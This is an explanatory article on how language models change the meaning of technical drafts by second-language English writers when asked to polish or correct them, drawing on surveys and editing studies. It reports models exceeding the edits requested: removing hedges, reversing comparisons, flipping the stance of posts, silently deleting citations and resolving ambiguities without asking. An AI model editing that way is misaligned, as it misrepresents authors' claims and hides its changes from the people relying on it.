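# Changes of meaning when language models rewrite technical documents by non-native English writers

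## Why second-language writers use language models, and what a rewrite can change

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can turn clumsy English into fluent English. Many researchers and engineers who write English as a second language (L2 writers) use them for polishing, which means finishing a draft and then asking the model to improve the language without changing the meaning. But the model sometimes changes the meaning anyway, for example by deleting a "may", dropping a citation, or giving an ambiguous sentence a single clear meaning that the author did not intend. Meaning drift is any difference between the meaning the author intended and the meaning of the rewritten text.

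Few experiments have tested current models on technical documents by second-language writers. Much of the evidence comes from related cases, such as student essays, older models or writers whose first language was not recorded, so it matters which of these each result comes from.

### What English costs a second-language writer

The extra time that non-native speakers can spend writing in English helps explain the demand for polishing. Amano, Ramírez-Castañeda and colleagues surveyed 908 environmental scientists of eight nationalities for *The manifold costs of being a non-native English speaker in science* (2023). Among those with only one English-language paper, non-native speakers from countries with moderate English proficiency spent a median of 51% more time writing a paper than native speakers did. For countries with low proficiency, the figure was 30%. The survey found no such difference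 among researchers later in their careers, so experience seems to close the gap.

In the same early-career group, 36% to 38% of the non-native speakers also reported that a journal had rejected a paper of theirs because of its English, compared with 14% of the native speakers. About 43% of non-native speakers said that journals often or always asked them to improve their English during revision, compared with 3.4% of native speakers. These are self-reports, and an author cannot always know why an editor rejected a paper. Similar differences have been reported outside ecology. *Linguistic challenges of writing papers in English for scholarly publication*, a study of Chinese academics in science and engineering, cites earlier work in which Chinese authors received more rejections and more demands for major revision than English-speaking colleagues.

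Second-language writers used to get help with their English by asking favours or paying for editing. In *Disadvantages in preparing and publishing scientific papers*, Ramírez-Castañeda (2020) surveyed 49 Colombian biologists who held or were working towards a doctorate. They estimated that writing a paper took 211 hours of work in English and 115 in Spanish, with very wide variation between individuals. Of these biologists, 94% had asked someone to edit their English as a favour, and 59% had paid for editing. At 2018 prices, editing one article cost between a quarter and a half of a monthly Colombian doctoral salary of $947.

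Human editing is still expensive. The publisher's page *Achieve Publication Readiness with Springer Nature* lists language editing from $91 and more extensive editing from $312. MDPI, another publisher, lists prices from 76 Swiss francs on its *Author Services* page. Editage's *Service details and pricing* lists rates from 4.25 cents a word, or about $219 for a biomedical paper of median length (some 5,150 words). That is nearly a quarter of the monthly salary in the Colombian study, if the salary has not changed since.

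A chatbot costs little or nothing, and there is no wait. *Does ChatGPT enhance equity for global health publications?* (August, Gray and colleagues, 2026) compared a human copyeditor with a version of GPT-4o on two draft papers by Ugandan health researchers. The copyeditor needed about four hours a paper, while the model answered almost at once. Low cost and speed probably matter most to people who never had an editor. In the survey by Amano and colleagues, researchers from Bangladesh and Nepal neither asked someone to edit as a favour nor paid an editing service for most of their papers. *AI-mediated translation presents two possible futures for academic publishing* (Amano, Bowker and Burton-Jones, 2025) describes a possible future in which everyone in science writes, reviews and reads in their own language, while AI translates and edits.

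### How many papers show signs of a model

Many second-language writers now use language models. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, examined 1.19 million open-access biomedical papers from 2017 to 2025. They estimate that in 2025 about 72% of papers from countries without a native-English majority showed signs of LLM-assisted writing, compared with 37% from countries with one. The estimates were 85% for South Korea, 82% for China, 53% for Germany and 28% for the United Kingdom. They assigned papers to countries by the first author's affiliation, which is at best a rough guide to first language. For example, a Korean postdoc in Boston counts as American.

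The estimate rests on vocabulary. In earlier work the same group had picked out 379 words that fit any research topic, such as "these", "potential" and "delves", and that became markedly more common after chatbots arrived. Take one such word. Let q be the share of papers that contain it, h the share one would expect if nobody used a model (extrapolated from 2018 to 2022), m the share among papers that a model has touched, and β the proportion of such papers. Then

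q = (1 − β)h + βm

Nobody can observe m, but it cannot exceed 1, so β must be at least (q − h)/(1 − h). For "these" in abstracts from December 2025, q was 0.50 and h was 0.33, so β was at least 0.17/0.67, or 25%. Because a single word gives a weak bound, the researchers counted papers containing at least one word from a larger set, and looked for the set that gave the highest bound without too much statistical error. When nearly every model-edited paper contains a word from the set, m is close to 1 and the bound is close to the true share. On simulated data, the procedure came within two percentage points of the true share.

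The weakest part of the estimate is h, because people may have started to pick up the words that models overuse, or to avoid them. Holzwarth and colleagues concede that a trend line from 2022 becomes less reliable each year. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026), which also studies word frequencies, cites the objection that lexical change is not a calibrated measure of how widely authors use models. The gap between the two groups of countries is large enough that it would probably remain despite a fair amount of such error, but the exact percentages are less reliable.

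A bigger limitation for the question of meaning is that the method detects a model's involvement in any part of a paper but cannot distinguish a grammar fix from ghostwriting. Surveys help a little. In one survey of 816 researchers that Holzwarth and colleagues tabulate, run between November 2023 and April 2024, half used a model to "fix grammar or rephrase", 24% to rewrite for another style and 21% to draft paragraphs from ideas. But the first answer covers both correcting a verb and rewording a claim.

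The traces are also uneven within a paper. In 255-word samples from December 2025, the estimate was 68% for Discussion sections and 32% for Methods. The Colombian biologists had found the Discussion hardest to write and the Methods easiest. It makes sense that writers seek help where the English is hardest. But the Discussion is also where they interpret their results and decide how strongly to state their conclusions, so a small change of wording can do more damage there than in a list of reagents.

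### What a chat model does with a draft

A human copyeditor works on the author's file and leaves most of it alone, whereas a chat model normally generates the whole text anew. The model produces one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and each choice depends on the instruction, the draft and the tokens already produced. Even a sentence that comes back unchanged has been generated again, so any sentence can change, including those that had nothing wrong with them.

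The reply also comes without a list of edits. August and colleagues had to make one with the "compare" function in Microsoft Word, which took about 30 minutes a paper. The grammar checker Grammarly, which they also tested, showed changes one at a time for the user to accept or reject, and reviewing them took about five minutes. Some newer writing tools run the comparison automatically, but someone who pastes a paragraph into a chat window and copies the answer back sees only the finished text.

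How much of the draft the model may change depends on the request, and writers make at least four kinds. Correcting a text means repairing its errors and leaving correct wording alone; each such repair is a minimal edit. Polishing also allows fluency edits, which change acceptable wording to try to make it sound more natural. A paraphrase should express the same content in different words, so the model may change any of the wording but not the claims. A writer revising for reviewers wants the content itself to change, for example by adding a limitation, narrowing a claim or answering an objection. Changing "may reduce" to "reduces" is therefore a mistake in a correction but could be right in a revision that adds new data.

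Editing companies sell some of these services separately. *Achieve Publication Readiness with Springer Nature* lists one tier for grammar, clarity and style, a second that adds structure, logic and flow, and "scientific editing" from $1,545, which includes a developmental edit of the findings. In a chat window, only the writer's prompt separates these services, and everyday wording blurs the distinction. August and colleagues used a prompt that begins with "copy edit", moves on to spelling and grammar, and then requests better clarity, readability, flow and style. It combines correction and polishing in one request, and is probably close to what most people type.

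In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) gave three commercial models 86 argumentative essays by university students, with separate prompts for general revision, minimal edits, grammar only, completion and expansion. The models changed the meaning even under the grammar prompt. This is an example of overcorrection, which means changing text that contained no error when the writer asked only for correction. The essays were opinion pieces about self-driving cars, which are very different from technical reports, and the students had not written them for a journal.

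### Four layers of meaning

"Keep the meaning" sounds like one instruction, but a text has several kinds of meaning, and a rewrite can preserve some while losing others.

The most obvious part of a technical document's meaning is the facts it states: what was done, to how many specimens, with what result, and according to which source. An author can check these against a notebook or a reference list.

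Expressed certainty is how sure a text sounds about a claim, whether or not the claim is true. Writers lower it with hedges (words or phrases that limit commitment, such as "may", "suggests" or "possibly") and raise it with boosters (such as "clearly" or "proves"). In technical writing, a hedge often shows how strong the evidence is, even if it looks like timidity or padding. L2 writers learn to use hedges on purpose. *Auntie Alligator's List of Don'ts* (Skorge, 2021), a usage guide for German-speaking students at Bielefeld University, advises those who cannot find an authority for an assertion to hedge it, for example with "there seem to be".

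Structure and emphasis cover the order of the points and which ones get their own sentence or only a subordinate clause. Changing these can change what a reader takes to be the main finding, even when the facts stay the same. The last layer is stance and voice, meaning the author's position on the subject and the style that makes the prose recognisably theirs.

In the study by Abdulhai and colleagues, one edit changed the meaning of a sentence from a student essay in several ways. The student had written that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that "perhaps America is not ready" for self-driving cars. Claude Haiku, given the grammar prompt, returned "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" and dropped "perhaps". The comparison is now reversed, the conclusion sounds firmer, and the two no longer fit together. In another essay, a general edit by GPT-5 mini changed the emphasis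 by reducing a full sentence of objections to the remark that the technology is imperfect. Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to expand a third essay, lost some of the writer's voice by removing a joking reference to *Back to the Future*. The researchers picked these passages as illustrations, so they don't show how often such changes happen.

### An invented example: the coating report

The following draft is invented. Its author is a German-speaking engineer.

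> We tested the coating on 12 steel plates. The coating may reduce corrosion in sea water. Eventually the effect comes from the zinc. We controlled the plates each week.

The grammar is fine, but two of the words are false friends, words that resemble a word in another language but mean something else. German "eventuell" means "possibly", according to University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Unit 16*, a chapter of a textbook on reading German, and University of Marburg's *False Friends*. English "eventually" corresponds to "schließlich" or "endlich". German "kontrollieren" often means "to inspect". Skorge warns students about this word, explaining that in English you check the air pressure in your tyres but control dogs, horses or aircraft. So the engineer means that the effect *possibly* comes from the zinc, and that the team *inspected* the plates each week.

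A model asked to polish the draft might return this, also invented, with the critical words in bold:

> We tested the coating on 12 steel plates, which we **controlled** weekly. The coating **reduces** corrosion in sea water, an effect that **ultimately** stems from the zinc.

It reads better than the draft. Against what the engineer meant, it differs in four places.

| Draft | Intended meaning | Rewrite | Layer affected |
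|---|---|---|---|
| "may reduce" | may reduce | "reduces" | Expressed certainty |
| "Eventually the effect comes from the zinc" | Possibly the effect comes from the zinc | "ultimately stems from the zinc" | Expressed certainty |
| "controlled the plates" | inspected the plates | "controlled" | Facts stated |
| The zinc has its own sentence | A separate, tentative explanation | The zinc hangs on the main claim as "an effect that…" | Structure and emphasis |

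These changes also make the engineer sound more certain. The engineer reported a test and offered two guesses, but the rewrite reads as if they had established that the coating works and why.

The change from "may reduce" to "reduces" is the easiest to catch, since anyone who compares the two texts will see that the hedge is gone. The change from "eventually" to "ultimately" is harder to catch. The engineer meant "eventually" as a hedge, but the English word doesn't express one, so a reviewer who knew only the two English versions might accept "ultimately" as a faithful synonym. Meaning drift is therefore defined by what the author intended, because a rewrite can stay close to the words of a draft and still repeat the wrong meaning in more fluent English.

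A strong model might well guess the German behind the sentence and write "possibly", whereas a careful human editor would more likely ask the writer. In the comparison by August and colleagues, the human copyeditor flagged seven unclear passages for the authors to clarify. The model flagged none, although it was instructed to point out unclear text and leave it unrevised.

The error in "controlled" is hard to find because the model moved the sentence but kept the verb. A reader may now think that the team regulated the conditions of the plates, or even that the plates served as controls, the untreated specimens in an experiment. Word's compare function would mark the old sentence as removed and the new clause as added, but because both contain the same verb, the edit would look like a harmless change of position. To find the error, the engineer has to doubt a word that was in the original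 and looks correct to a German speaker.

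## Edits that go beyond the corrections requested

The rewrite of the coating report kept "controlled", which was wrong, and changed "may reduce", which was right. Researchers in grammatical error correction, who build systems that correct writing mistakes, have long counted such changes to correct wording, mostly in essays by people learning English. They treat minimal edits and fluency edits as separate tasks, and a system overcorrects when it makes fluency edits in a task that allows only minimal ones.

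### Scoring a correction

To score a system, researchers compare its output with a reference, which is a person's correction of the same sentence. A program such as ERRANT aligns the original with both the output and the reference, and lists the edits in each. Each edit records a position in the original, the words removed and the words added. A system's edit counts as correct only if the reference contains the same one.

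Suppose a learner writes "The coating reduce corrosion in sea water because it contains the zinc." A human corrector changes "reduce" to "reduces" and deletes "the" before "zinc". A model returns "The coating mitigates corrosion in seawater because it contains zinc." The model also deletes "the", but it changes "reduce" to "mitigates" and "sea water" to "seawater", which the corrector did not do.

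Precision (P) is the share of the system's edits that match the reference, here one in three. Recall (R) is the share of the reference's edits that the system made, here one in two. Overcorrection lowers precision, and missed errors lower recall. The F-score combines the two:

F_β = (1 + β²) · P · R / (β² · P + R)

The value of β sets how much recall counts relative to precision. At β = 1 they count equally. Minimal-edit research uses β = 0.5, which favours precision:

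F₀.₅ = 1.25 · P · R / (0.25 · P + R)

A system with precision 0.6 and recall 0.8 has an F₀.₅ score of 0.6 / 0.95, or about 0.63. A system with precision 0.8 and recall 0.6 scores 0.6 / 0.8, or 0.75. With β = 1, both would score about 0.69. F₀.₅ therefore favors the system that corrects fewer errors but makes fewer unwanted changes.

*Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* (Staruch, Graliński and Dzienisiewicz, 2025) explains that the standard benchmarks treat a wrong suggestion as worse than an overlooked error. This preference comes from work with language learners, and the same reasoning suits technical documents. A missing article rarely misleads a reader, but an unrequested change can put a mistake into a sentence that the author had no reason to check again.

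F₀.₅ measures how well a model avoids unwanted edits, though, not whether its edits change the meaning. In the example, "mitigates" repairs the verb ending, but it counts as one unwanted edit and one missed error because the reference has "reduces". The score also penalises "seawater" exactly as much as it would penalise deleting a "may".

### How much models overcorrect learners' essays

Chat models overcorrected from the start. *Leveraging What's Overfixed* (Park, Do and Lee, 2025) tabulates earlier results on the development set of BEA-2019, a benchmark made up mostly of learners' essays. Of GPT-4's edits, 42.5% matched the reference corrections (precision), and it made 45.0% of the corrections in the reference (recall). EditScorer, a smaller system trained specifically for correction, missed more errors, with a recall of 36.1%, but 67.3% of its edits matched the reference.

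Karpo and Chernodub (2026), in *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections*, repeated the exercise with seven newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1-Pro. Their plainest prompt asked the model to fix all grammar and spelling errors in a sentence, or to copy it exactly if there were none. This is more explicit than what many people ask a chatbot, yet precision on the development set was still often below 45%. The two studies used different prompts, so the comparison is rough, but several models from 2026 seem to have been no more restrained than GPT-4 when given only a plain request.

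Better instructions can reduce unrequested edits by language models. On the BEA-2019 test set, Gemini 3.1-Pro had a precision of about 53% with a plain prompt, so nearly half of its edits had no match in the reference corrections. Precision rose to 74% when Karpo and Chernodub banned rewriting, listed the types of error the model could correct, added worked examples and sent 15 sentences at a time. Tuning the prompt for Gemini models raised it to 82%, equal to the best single model trained for grammatical error correction.

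Some of the unmatched edits were probably good, because the references contain mistakes too. Staruch and colleagues discovered this by accident when they asked a Llama model to repair only the spacing around words and punctuation in the reference texts of three datasets. In 6% to 8% of the examples, the model also changed something else, which was itself overcorrection. But when they checked the 284 altered examples in the BEA-2019 development set by hand, they judged 81% of the changes necessary. For instance, the human correctors had overlooked a doubled "and". Staruch and colleagues estimate that at least 5% of the references in that set still contain an error, and a model that corrects one of these errors gets a lower precision score.

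These figures are for isolated sentences from learners' essays. Karpo and Chernodub leave open how their results apply to professional editing, and the figures cannot be used as an overcorrection rate for journal papers.

### Eighty-six essays and their authors' own revisions

A benchmark's reference text comes from someone other than the original writer. Abdulhai and colleagues had a better comparison, the writers' own revisions. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, 86 students drafted opinion essays on self-driving cars. They revised them after an expert commented on each draft, covering everything from word choice to claims and evidence. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the first drafts to Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini and compared the results with the students' revisions. All three are small, cheap models, now noticeably less capable than the best ones. The paper does not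 separate the results by the students' first language.

The models received five kinds of request, each with and without the expert's comments. Two of them bear on correction. The grammar prompt was "Revise this essay for grammar." The prompt labelled "minimal" was "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count." A model could follow the second prompt and still rewrite every sentence, so the results for "minimal" edits cannot show that models ignore requests for minimal edits.

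One of the measures was how far the vocabulary moved. For each word, let p be its share of all the words in the draft, q its share in the revision, and m the average of the two. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is then

JSD = ½ Σ p · log(p/m) + ½ Σ q · log(q/m)

where each sum runs over all the words. It is zero when both texts use the same words equally often, and it reaches its maximum when they have no word in common. The students' own revisions clustered between 0.2 and 0.3. The models' averages were:

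| Model | Grammar, no comments | Grammar, with comments | "Minimal", with comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.189 | 0.320 | 0.570 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.252 | 0.375 | 0.576 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.284 | 0.479 | 0.616 |

The first column is the closest to what happens when a writer pastes in a draft and asks for grammar corrections. There the models changed the vocabulary about as much as the students did when they revised, even though the students were answering comments on their arguments and the models were supposed to be fixing grammar. In the second column, the prompt contained both a grammar request and an expert's notes on claims and evidence, and the model seems to have acted on both. The "minimal" edits in the third column were not minimal, since Claude's figure there is higher than the 0.476 it reached when asked for a general revision with the same comments.

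The models also changed the mix of word classes more than the students did. Under the "minimal" prompt, the models' versions had 40% to 87% more adjectives and 31% to 56% fewer pronouns than the drafts, which makes a personal essay sound like a report. The students' own revisions typically changed any word class by less than 5%. Abdulhai and colleagues plot far smaller decreases for grammar requests without comments, roughly 10% at most.

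The researchers measured the shift in meaning with embeddings. A model turns each essay into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar content should lie close together, and a standard technique then reduces the lists to points on a two-dimensional map. The students' revisions moved their essays short distances in many directions, while the models moved them further, all in much the same direction, into a part of the map with no human essays. The size of the shift again depended heavily on the prompt. Without the expert's comments, the grammar prompt produced a shift of 0.039 for Gemini and 0.051 for GPT-5 mini, compared with 0.347 and 0.240 under the "minimal" prompt.

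Grammar edits could still do harm, even though the shift was small. The comparison of perks and cons that Claude Haiku reversed contained no grammatical error. The model replaced "perks" with "benefits" and "cons" with "drawbacks", and a copyeditor might defend both choices as more formal. But it also swapped the order of the two nouns and left "do not outweigh" between them. The comparison now favors self-driving cars, but the sentence still concludes that America is not ready for them.

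The same edit added claims. The student had predicted "lingering tension" while self-driving cars were being introduced. In the edited version, the tension will "last until production costs are reduced", and America is not ready "until we can implement them efficiently to truly reap their advantages". The edit turned the student's doubt about whether to adopt the cars into a question of when to adopt them. A request from the expert for a fuller conclusion could explain the additions, but no sensible comment would explain the reversal.

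In a second published sample, GPT-5 mini was asked to revise a student's text for grammar but also changed its argument. The student argued that self-driving cars would be "more of a hindrance to society than a help" and thought that time and energy would be better spent on improving ordinary cars and educating drivers. The model added a passage on how poorly current AI copes with weather and sudden obstacles. It also limited the student's verdict to "the near term" and ended by recommending that "cautious, well-regulated testing" continue, a recommendation the student had not made.

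The best-known figure from the paper, a 68.9% rise in neutral essays, should not be quoted as a risk of editing, because it comes from a different experiment and concerns people who let a model generate much of their text. Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 native English speakers in the United States to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use GPT-4o mini in any way they liked. Roughly half of the 55 either did without the model or used it for little more than information and advice, and their essays resembled those of the control group. The others let it generate much of their text, and the share of their essays that took no side was 68.9% higher in relative terms than in the control group, according to a model that classified the essays. Because participants chose how heavily to rely on GPT-4o mini, those with weaker opinions on the question may have been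 readier to let it write for them.

### Changed wording or changed meaning?

Abdulhai and colleagues treat a shift in embeddings as a shift in meaning. But embeddings depend on wording as well as content, so the measure cannot be used to distinguish a changed claim from a new style. All three models cut pronouns and added adjectives, which alone could shift every essay's embedding in the same direction, even if each student's argument stayed the same.

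The measures can shift a lot after a harmless edit, and they can also miss a damaging one. "The benefits do not outweigh the drawbacks" and "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" contain the same words equally often, so the vocabulary divergence between them is zero. Embeddings do take account of word order, but the embeddings of two sentences this similar would usually be close together.

Two further tests would help to separate changes in wording from changes in meaning. One would measure the shift caused by paraphrases that human readers had judged faithful, to show how large a shift style alone produces. In the other, readers would compare the claims in each pair of essays. The paper instead gives examples of changed conclusions and does not report how many of the 86 essays ended up with a different argument.

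The examples suggest that the revisions changed some content as well as style. One student was wary of self-driving cars, would not buy one and trusted drivers to take responsibility for themselves. After a general revision by GPT-5 mini, the essay's conclusion opened with support for "continued development and careful integration" of the technology. The general revision of a second, sceptical essay also added proposals for controlled, low-risk deployment. The two essays made different arguments but gained the same kind of policy advice, which a change of style alone would not explain. Both were general revisions, though, which give a model more licence to alter the argument than a grammar request does.

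### Political posts that changed sides

One way around the problem is to measure a single, well-defined part of the meaning, such as whether the writer is for or against something. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*. They gave nine models short Twitter posts on six contested topics. The models had a standing instruction to make the posts clear and concise while keeping the user's voice and meaning, and were asked to improve each post, polish it or make it more engaging. Classifiers scored the stance of each post before and after the rewrite.

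Some rewrites reversed a post's position. Gemma 3 12B turned 61% of the posts opposing feminism into posts that the classifiers labeled supportive, while fewer than 1% changed in the other direction. GPT-5.6 Luna, the only proprietary model in the study, made the first change much less often, in 19% of cases, and the reverse change again in under 1%. For posts about Hillary Clinton, its rates were about 2% and 0.5%, respectively. In one example, a post mocked alarm about melting ice and carried the hashtag "#climatechangehoax". A small Mistral model took the sarcasm literally and returned a sincere warning with the hashtag "#ClimateAction".

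The classifiers mislabelled about 18% of the human-written posts on feminism, so some of Luna's 19% may be measurement error, but error of that size could not produce Gemma's 61%. When the researchers changed the standing instruction to make Gemma more conservative or more liberal, the measured bias shifted in the same direction, as expected if the scores reflect stance.

Slogans and sarcasm are very different from a methods section, and asking for "more engaging" text invites a heavier rewrite than most engineers would want. The result still applies to technical documents in one respect, because the model sometimes changed the meaning despite being told to keep it, even when the meaning was as simple as for or against.

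### Why models over-edit

Researchers have proposed three main explanations for unrequested edits, and all three can be true at once. The explanations are that models tend to produce probable phrasing, that they are trained on answers people prefer, and that users' requests are vague.

Models tend towards probable phrasing because they regenerate even the sentences they leave unchanged, and at each word they may produce a more likely alternative to the original. This small risk adds up over a long document. Suppose, for illustration, that a model keeps each correct word with a probability of 99.9%, independently of the others. A 200-word abstract would then have an 82% chance of coming back unchanged. A 5,000-word paper would contain five changed words on average, and its chance of having none would be below 1%.

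Staruch and colleagues attribute overcorrection partly to training models to predict the next token, but they do not test this. Goto, Sakai and Watanabe (2026) provide some indirect evidence in *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction*. They kept only the edits that recurred across several outputs and got better scores on most of nine benchmarks. This suggests that unneeded edits vary more between runs than needed ones, as they would if chance played a part. But chance cannot fully explain overcorrection, because Karpo and Chernodub still found a lot of it after switching off random sampling wherever the provider allowed, which makes a model pick the most likely token at each step.

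If this explanation is right, models should make more unrequested edits to second-language writers' text than to native speakers', because second-language writers more often use phrasing that is accurate but unusual, and models assign low probability to unusual phrasing. None of these experiments compared the two groups, so this remains a prediction.

The second explanation is that after a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further on examples of good answers and on people's choices between competing answers. Someone comparing two edited versions of a paragraph may well prefer the smoother one, and will not notice a lost nuance without knowing what the author meant. A model trained on many such choices would learn to polish. Abdulhai and colleagues similarly suggest that optimising for approval produces text that most people find convincing at the expense of what the individual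 writer intended. This is plausible, but testing it would require giving the same drafts to one model before and after this further training, which none of these studies did.

There is better evidence that a model can learn to leave correct text alone if its training data includes enough of it. Staruch and colleagues trained a Gemma model on corrected essays and varied how many of the sentences needed no correction. When every training sentence contained an error, the model's precision was 60.7%. With the original datasets, in which about a third of the sentences were already correct, precision was 69.0%. Adding more correct sentences raised it to 71.4%, although recall fell from 58.8% to 53.4% over the three versions.

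Training may also explain the direction of some edits. Tsirtsis and colleagues asked each model for its opinion on each topic and found a moderate correlation (r = 0.41) between those opinions and the slant of the model's edits. But on atheism, the models gave favourable opinions while their edits shifted posts against it, so a model's stated opinions do not reliably predict how it will edit someone else's text.

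Among the causes of extra edits, vague requests have the most direct evidence, because researchers can change the prompt and keep everything else the same. When Karpo and Chernodub replaced their plain prompt with one that demanded minimal edits and banned paraphrase, the precision of the small open model Qwen3-8B rose from 45% to 56%. F₀.₅ improved for six of the seven models and barely moved for Claude Opus 4.6. However, recall fell by 6 to 22 points across the models, so they left more real errors in place. Park and colleagues made the opposite change with GPT-3.5, removing an instruction to preserve the sentence structure and telling the model to find as many errors as it could. Precision on the BEA-2019 development set dropped from 52.8% to 48.2%, while recall rose by three points.

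How much a model changes also depends on the rest of the prompt, including the amount of text. In the study by Abdulhai and colleagues, adding expert comments to the grammar prompt increased the change in vocabulary by half or more. With the same instructions, Gemini 3.1-Pro left 34% of sentences unchanged when it received them one at a time and 51% when it received 120 together. Karpo and Chernodub suspect that the model's attention is spread more thinly over a long input, so that only the clear errors stand out, but they have not tested this.

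Many everyday requests also contain conflicting instructions. To follow "Improve the flow but keep my meaning", a model has to separate wording that carries meaning from wording that is only style, and in technical prose a "may" can look like either. A precise request removes much of the over-editing, but not all. Even with the best prompt Karpo and Chernodub found, 18% of Gemini's edits had no match in the reference.

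## Ambiguous sentences, technical terms and deleted details

A precise request makes a model more likely to leave correct wording alone, but some wrong wording looks correct. "We controlled the plates each week" has no grammatical error, so a model that repairs only errors will probably keep it, and the engineer's mistake stays in the report. "Eventually the effect comes from the zinc" is awkward enough that a model is likely to repair it, but the right repair depends on what the engineer meant, which is unclear from the sentence.

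### One sentence, several repairs

*Grammatical Error Correction* (2022), a survey of the field, states that correcting an error requires understanding what the writer meant. Many faulty sentences have several plausible corrections, and these can differ in meaning. The survey gives the example of the verb "try", after which the correct form of the next verb depends on whether the event took place. In an engineer's report, "we tried to heat the plate" suggests that the heating failed, while "we tried heating the plate" suggests that the plate got hot and the team watched what happened. Someone who writes "we tried heat the plate" could mean either.

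The zinc sentence has at least three repairs:

| Repair | Claim |
|---|---|
| "Over time, the effect comes from the zinc." | The zinc starts to matter later in the test |
| "Ultimately, the effect comes from the zinc." | The zinc is the root cause |
| "Possibly, the effect comes from the zinc." | The engineer suspects the zinc |

All three repairs are grammatical, and each would lead a colleague to a different next experiment: a longer test, a coating with more zinc, or a check on whether the zinc matters at all. *JELV* (2025), a project on judging individual corrections, prompts a model to give every valid correction of a sentence and requires each one to preserve the intended meaning. No editor could meet that requirement for the zinc sentence from the words alone, because at most one of the three repairs is what the engineer intended.

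The word "controlled" can mislead French speakers as well as German speakers. The European Commission's *Beware of false friends, jargon and abbreviations* lists it because French "contrôler" means "to check". *RILEC* (2026) collects more than 18,000 real and synthetic sentences with errors that Russian speakers similarly carry over into English. Its introduction reports that even trained professionals sometimes struggle to detect such errors. August and colleagues cite a test on four manuscripts in which ChatGPT-4, an early model, found every subject–verb agreement error but only 39% of the vocabulary errors.

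The awkwardness of the zinc sentence in the draft was useful, because a reviewer who stumbled over it might have asked the engineer what it meant. The rewritten clause, "an effect that ultimately stems from the zinc", is good English but misstates the author's meaning. Reviewers now have no reason to ask about it, and they can't tell from the finished text that the original was unclear.

### Why a model picks a reading instead of asking

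A human editor can query an unclear sentence in the margin. A chat model could add queries to its reply, but when asked to polish a text, it usually returns only the polished version, with one reading chosen for each unclear sentence.

*ConDABench* (2025), which concerns AI assistants for data analysis, offers an explanation based on probability. One interpretation of an ambiguous request is usually slightly more likely than the others, given the prompt and the training data, and a model that generates the most likely output will choose it every time. Suppose a model gives the reading "ultimately" a probability of 45%, "possibly" 35% and "over time" 20%. It will write "ultimately" in every run, although on those figures that reading is wrong more often than right. The engineer would see the same sentence if the probability were 99%.

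A model may fail to ask about an ambiguity because it does not recognise it, or because it recognises it and answers anyway. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, separated these possibilities by giving ten models 1,000 questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for example, has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 films. Most models recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions when asked whether they were ambiguous, but the models typically answered more than 95% of the time when simply given the question. The Claude models asked clarifying questions most often, but did so in at most about 5% of the ambiguous cases.

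The recognition figures slightly overstate the models' ability, because most of the models also labelled many clear questions as ambiguous. But this is far too small an effect to explain the gap between how often the models recognised ambiguity and how often they asked about it. Su and Cardie suspect that training causes the gap, since the people who rate a model's answers tend to reward direct replies, but they did not test this.

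They also found that the models asked for clarification even less often when they received relevant background passages with the question. This matters for editing because the usual advice would be to give the model more of the paper. More context could well help a model work out that "controlled" means "inspected", for instance if a table elsewhere lists weekly inspections. But if the context doesn't make the meaning clear, it may only make the model less likely to ask. The experiment used factual questions and models no newer than GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5, so it cannot show how often a current model would ask about a sentence in a draft.

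Models sometimes ask what an ambiguous phrase means. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) compared people and models in conversations about a shared task. In one case, where "the previous one" could refer to two things, a model asked which was meant, while the human participants rarely asked about ambiguities of this kind. But a request to polish a paragraph invites fewer questions than a conversation about a task. A model could also return several versions, as *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) proposes, each labelled with the interpretation behind it. This would at least show the engineer that "possibly" had been an option.

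### Two papers and three editors

The most direct evidence from second-language researchers' own drafts comes from August and colleagues' comparison. They selected the second paragraph of each introduction, methods, results and discussion section in the two Ugandan papers, eight paragraphs in all, along with one table from each paper. A professional copyeditor edited the papers, and in autumn 2024 the team ran the paragraphs through the free version of Grammarly and through a private University of Michigan tool based on GPT-4o. Four team members then agreed on a classification for every edit.

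| | GPT-4o tool | Grammarly | Human copyeditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling corrections | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Grammar corrections | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Punctuation, spacing and capitals | 14 | 0 | 4 |
| Readability changes | 83 | 5 | 21 |
| of which improvements | 51 | 2 | 19 |
| of which neutral | 20 | 3 | 1 |
| of which worse | 12 | 0 | 1 |
| Unclear passages flagged | 0 | 0 | 7 |

The judges rated 61% of the model's readability changes as improvements, compared with 90% of the copyeditor's, though the model made more improvements in total (51 against 19). An author who could reliably pick out the good changes would therefore gain more from the model, but second-language authors often use it because they find such judgements hard. August and colleagues worry that writers with less confidence in their English will accept every change.

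The last row of the table is the most important for ambiguous sentences. The copyeditor and the model received similar instructions to flag unclear text, but the model instead revised it according to its own interpretation. This instruction came at the end of a long list of other tasks in the model's prompt, so it may have had little influence. But when the team split the prompt into smaller steps for one paragraph, the edits were not substantially different.

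The model also removed ten pieces of key information from one of the papers, including citations and a reference to a table. The researchers had not expected this. They created a category for these deletions during the analysis but left them out of their totals, so the counts above don't include them. A missing citation is easy to overlook because the sentence usually reads just as well without it.

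The study covered only two papers, one copyeditor and one model from 2024, which is now well behind the best. The judges belonged to the team that runs the training programme where the copyeditor works, and may have favoured her. She saw each paper in full, while the model received one paragraph at a time, although none of her edits in the sample referred to another part of the paper. She also edited the tables, which neither tool could do, so the counts cover slightly different material. "Worse" meant less readable or poorer in style, so the count of twelve does not measure how many sentences changed in meaning.

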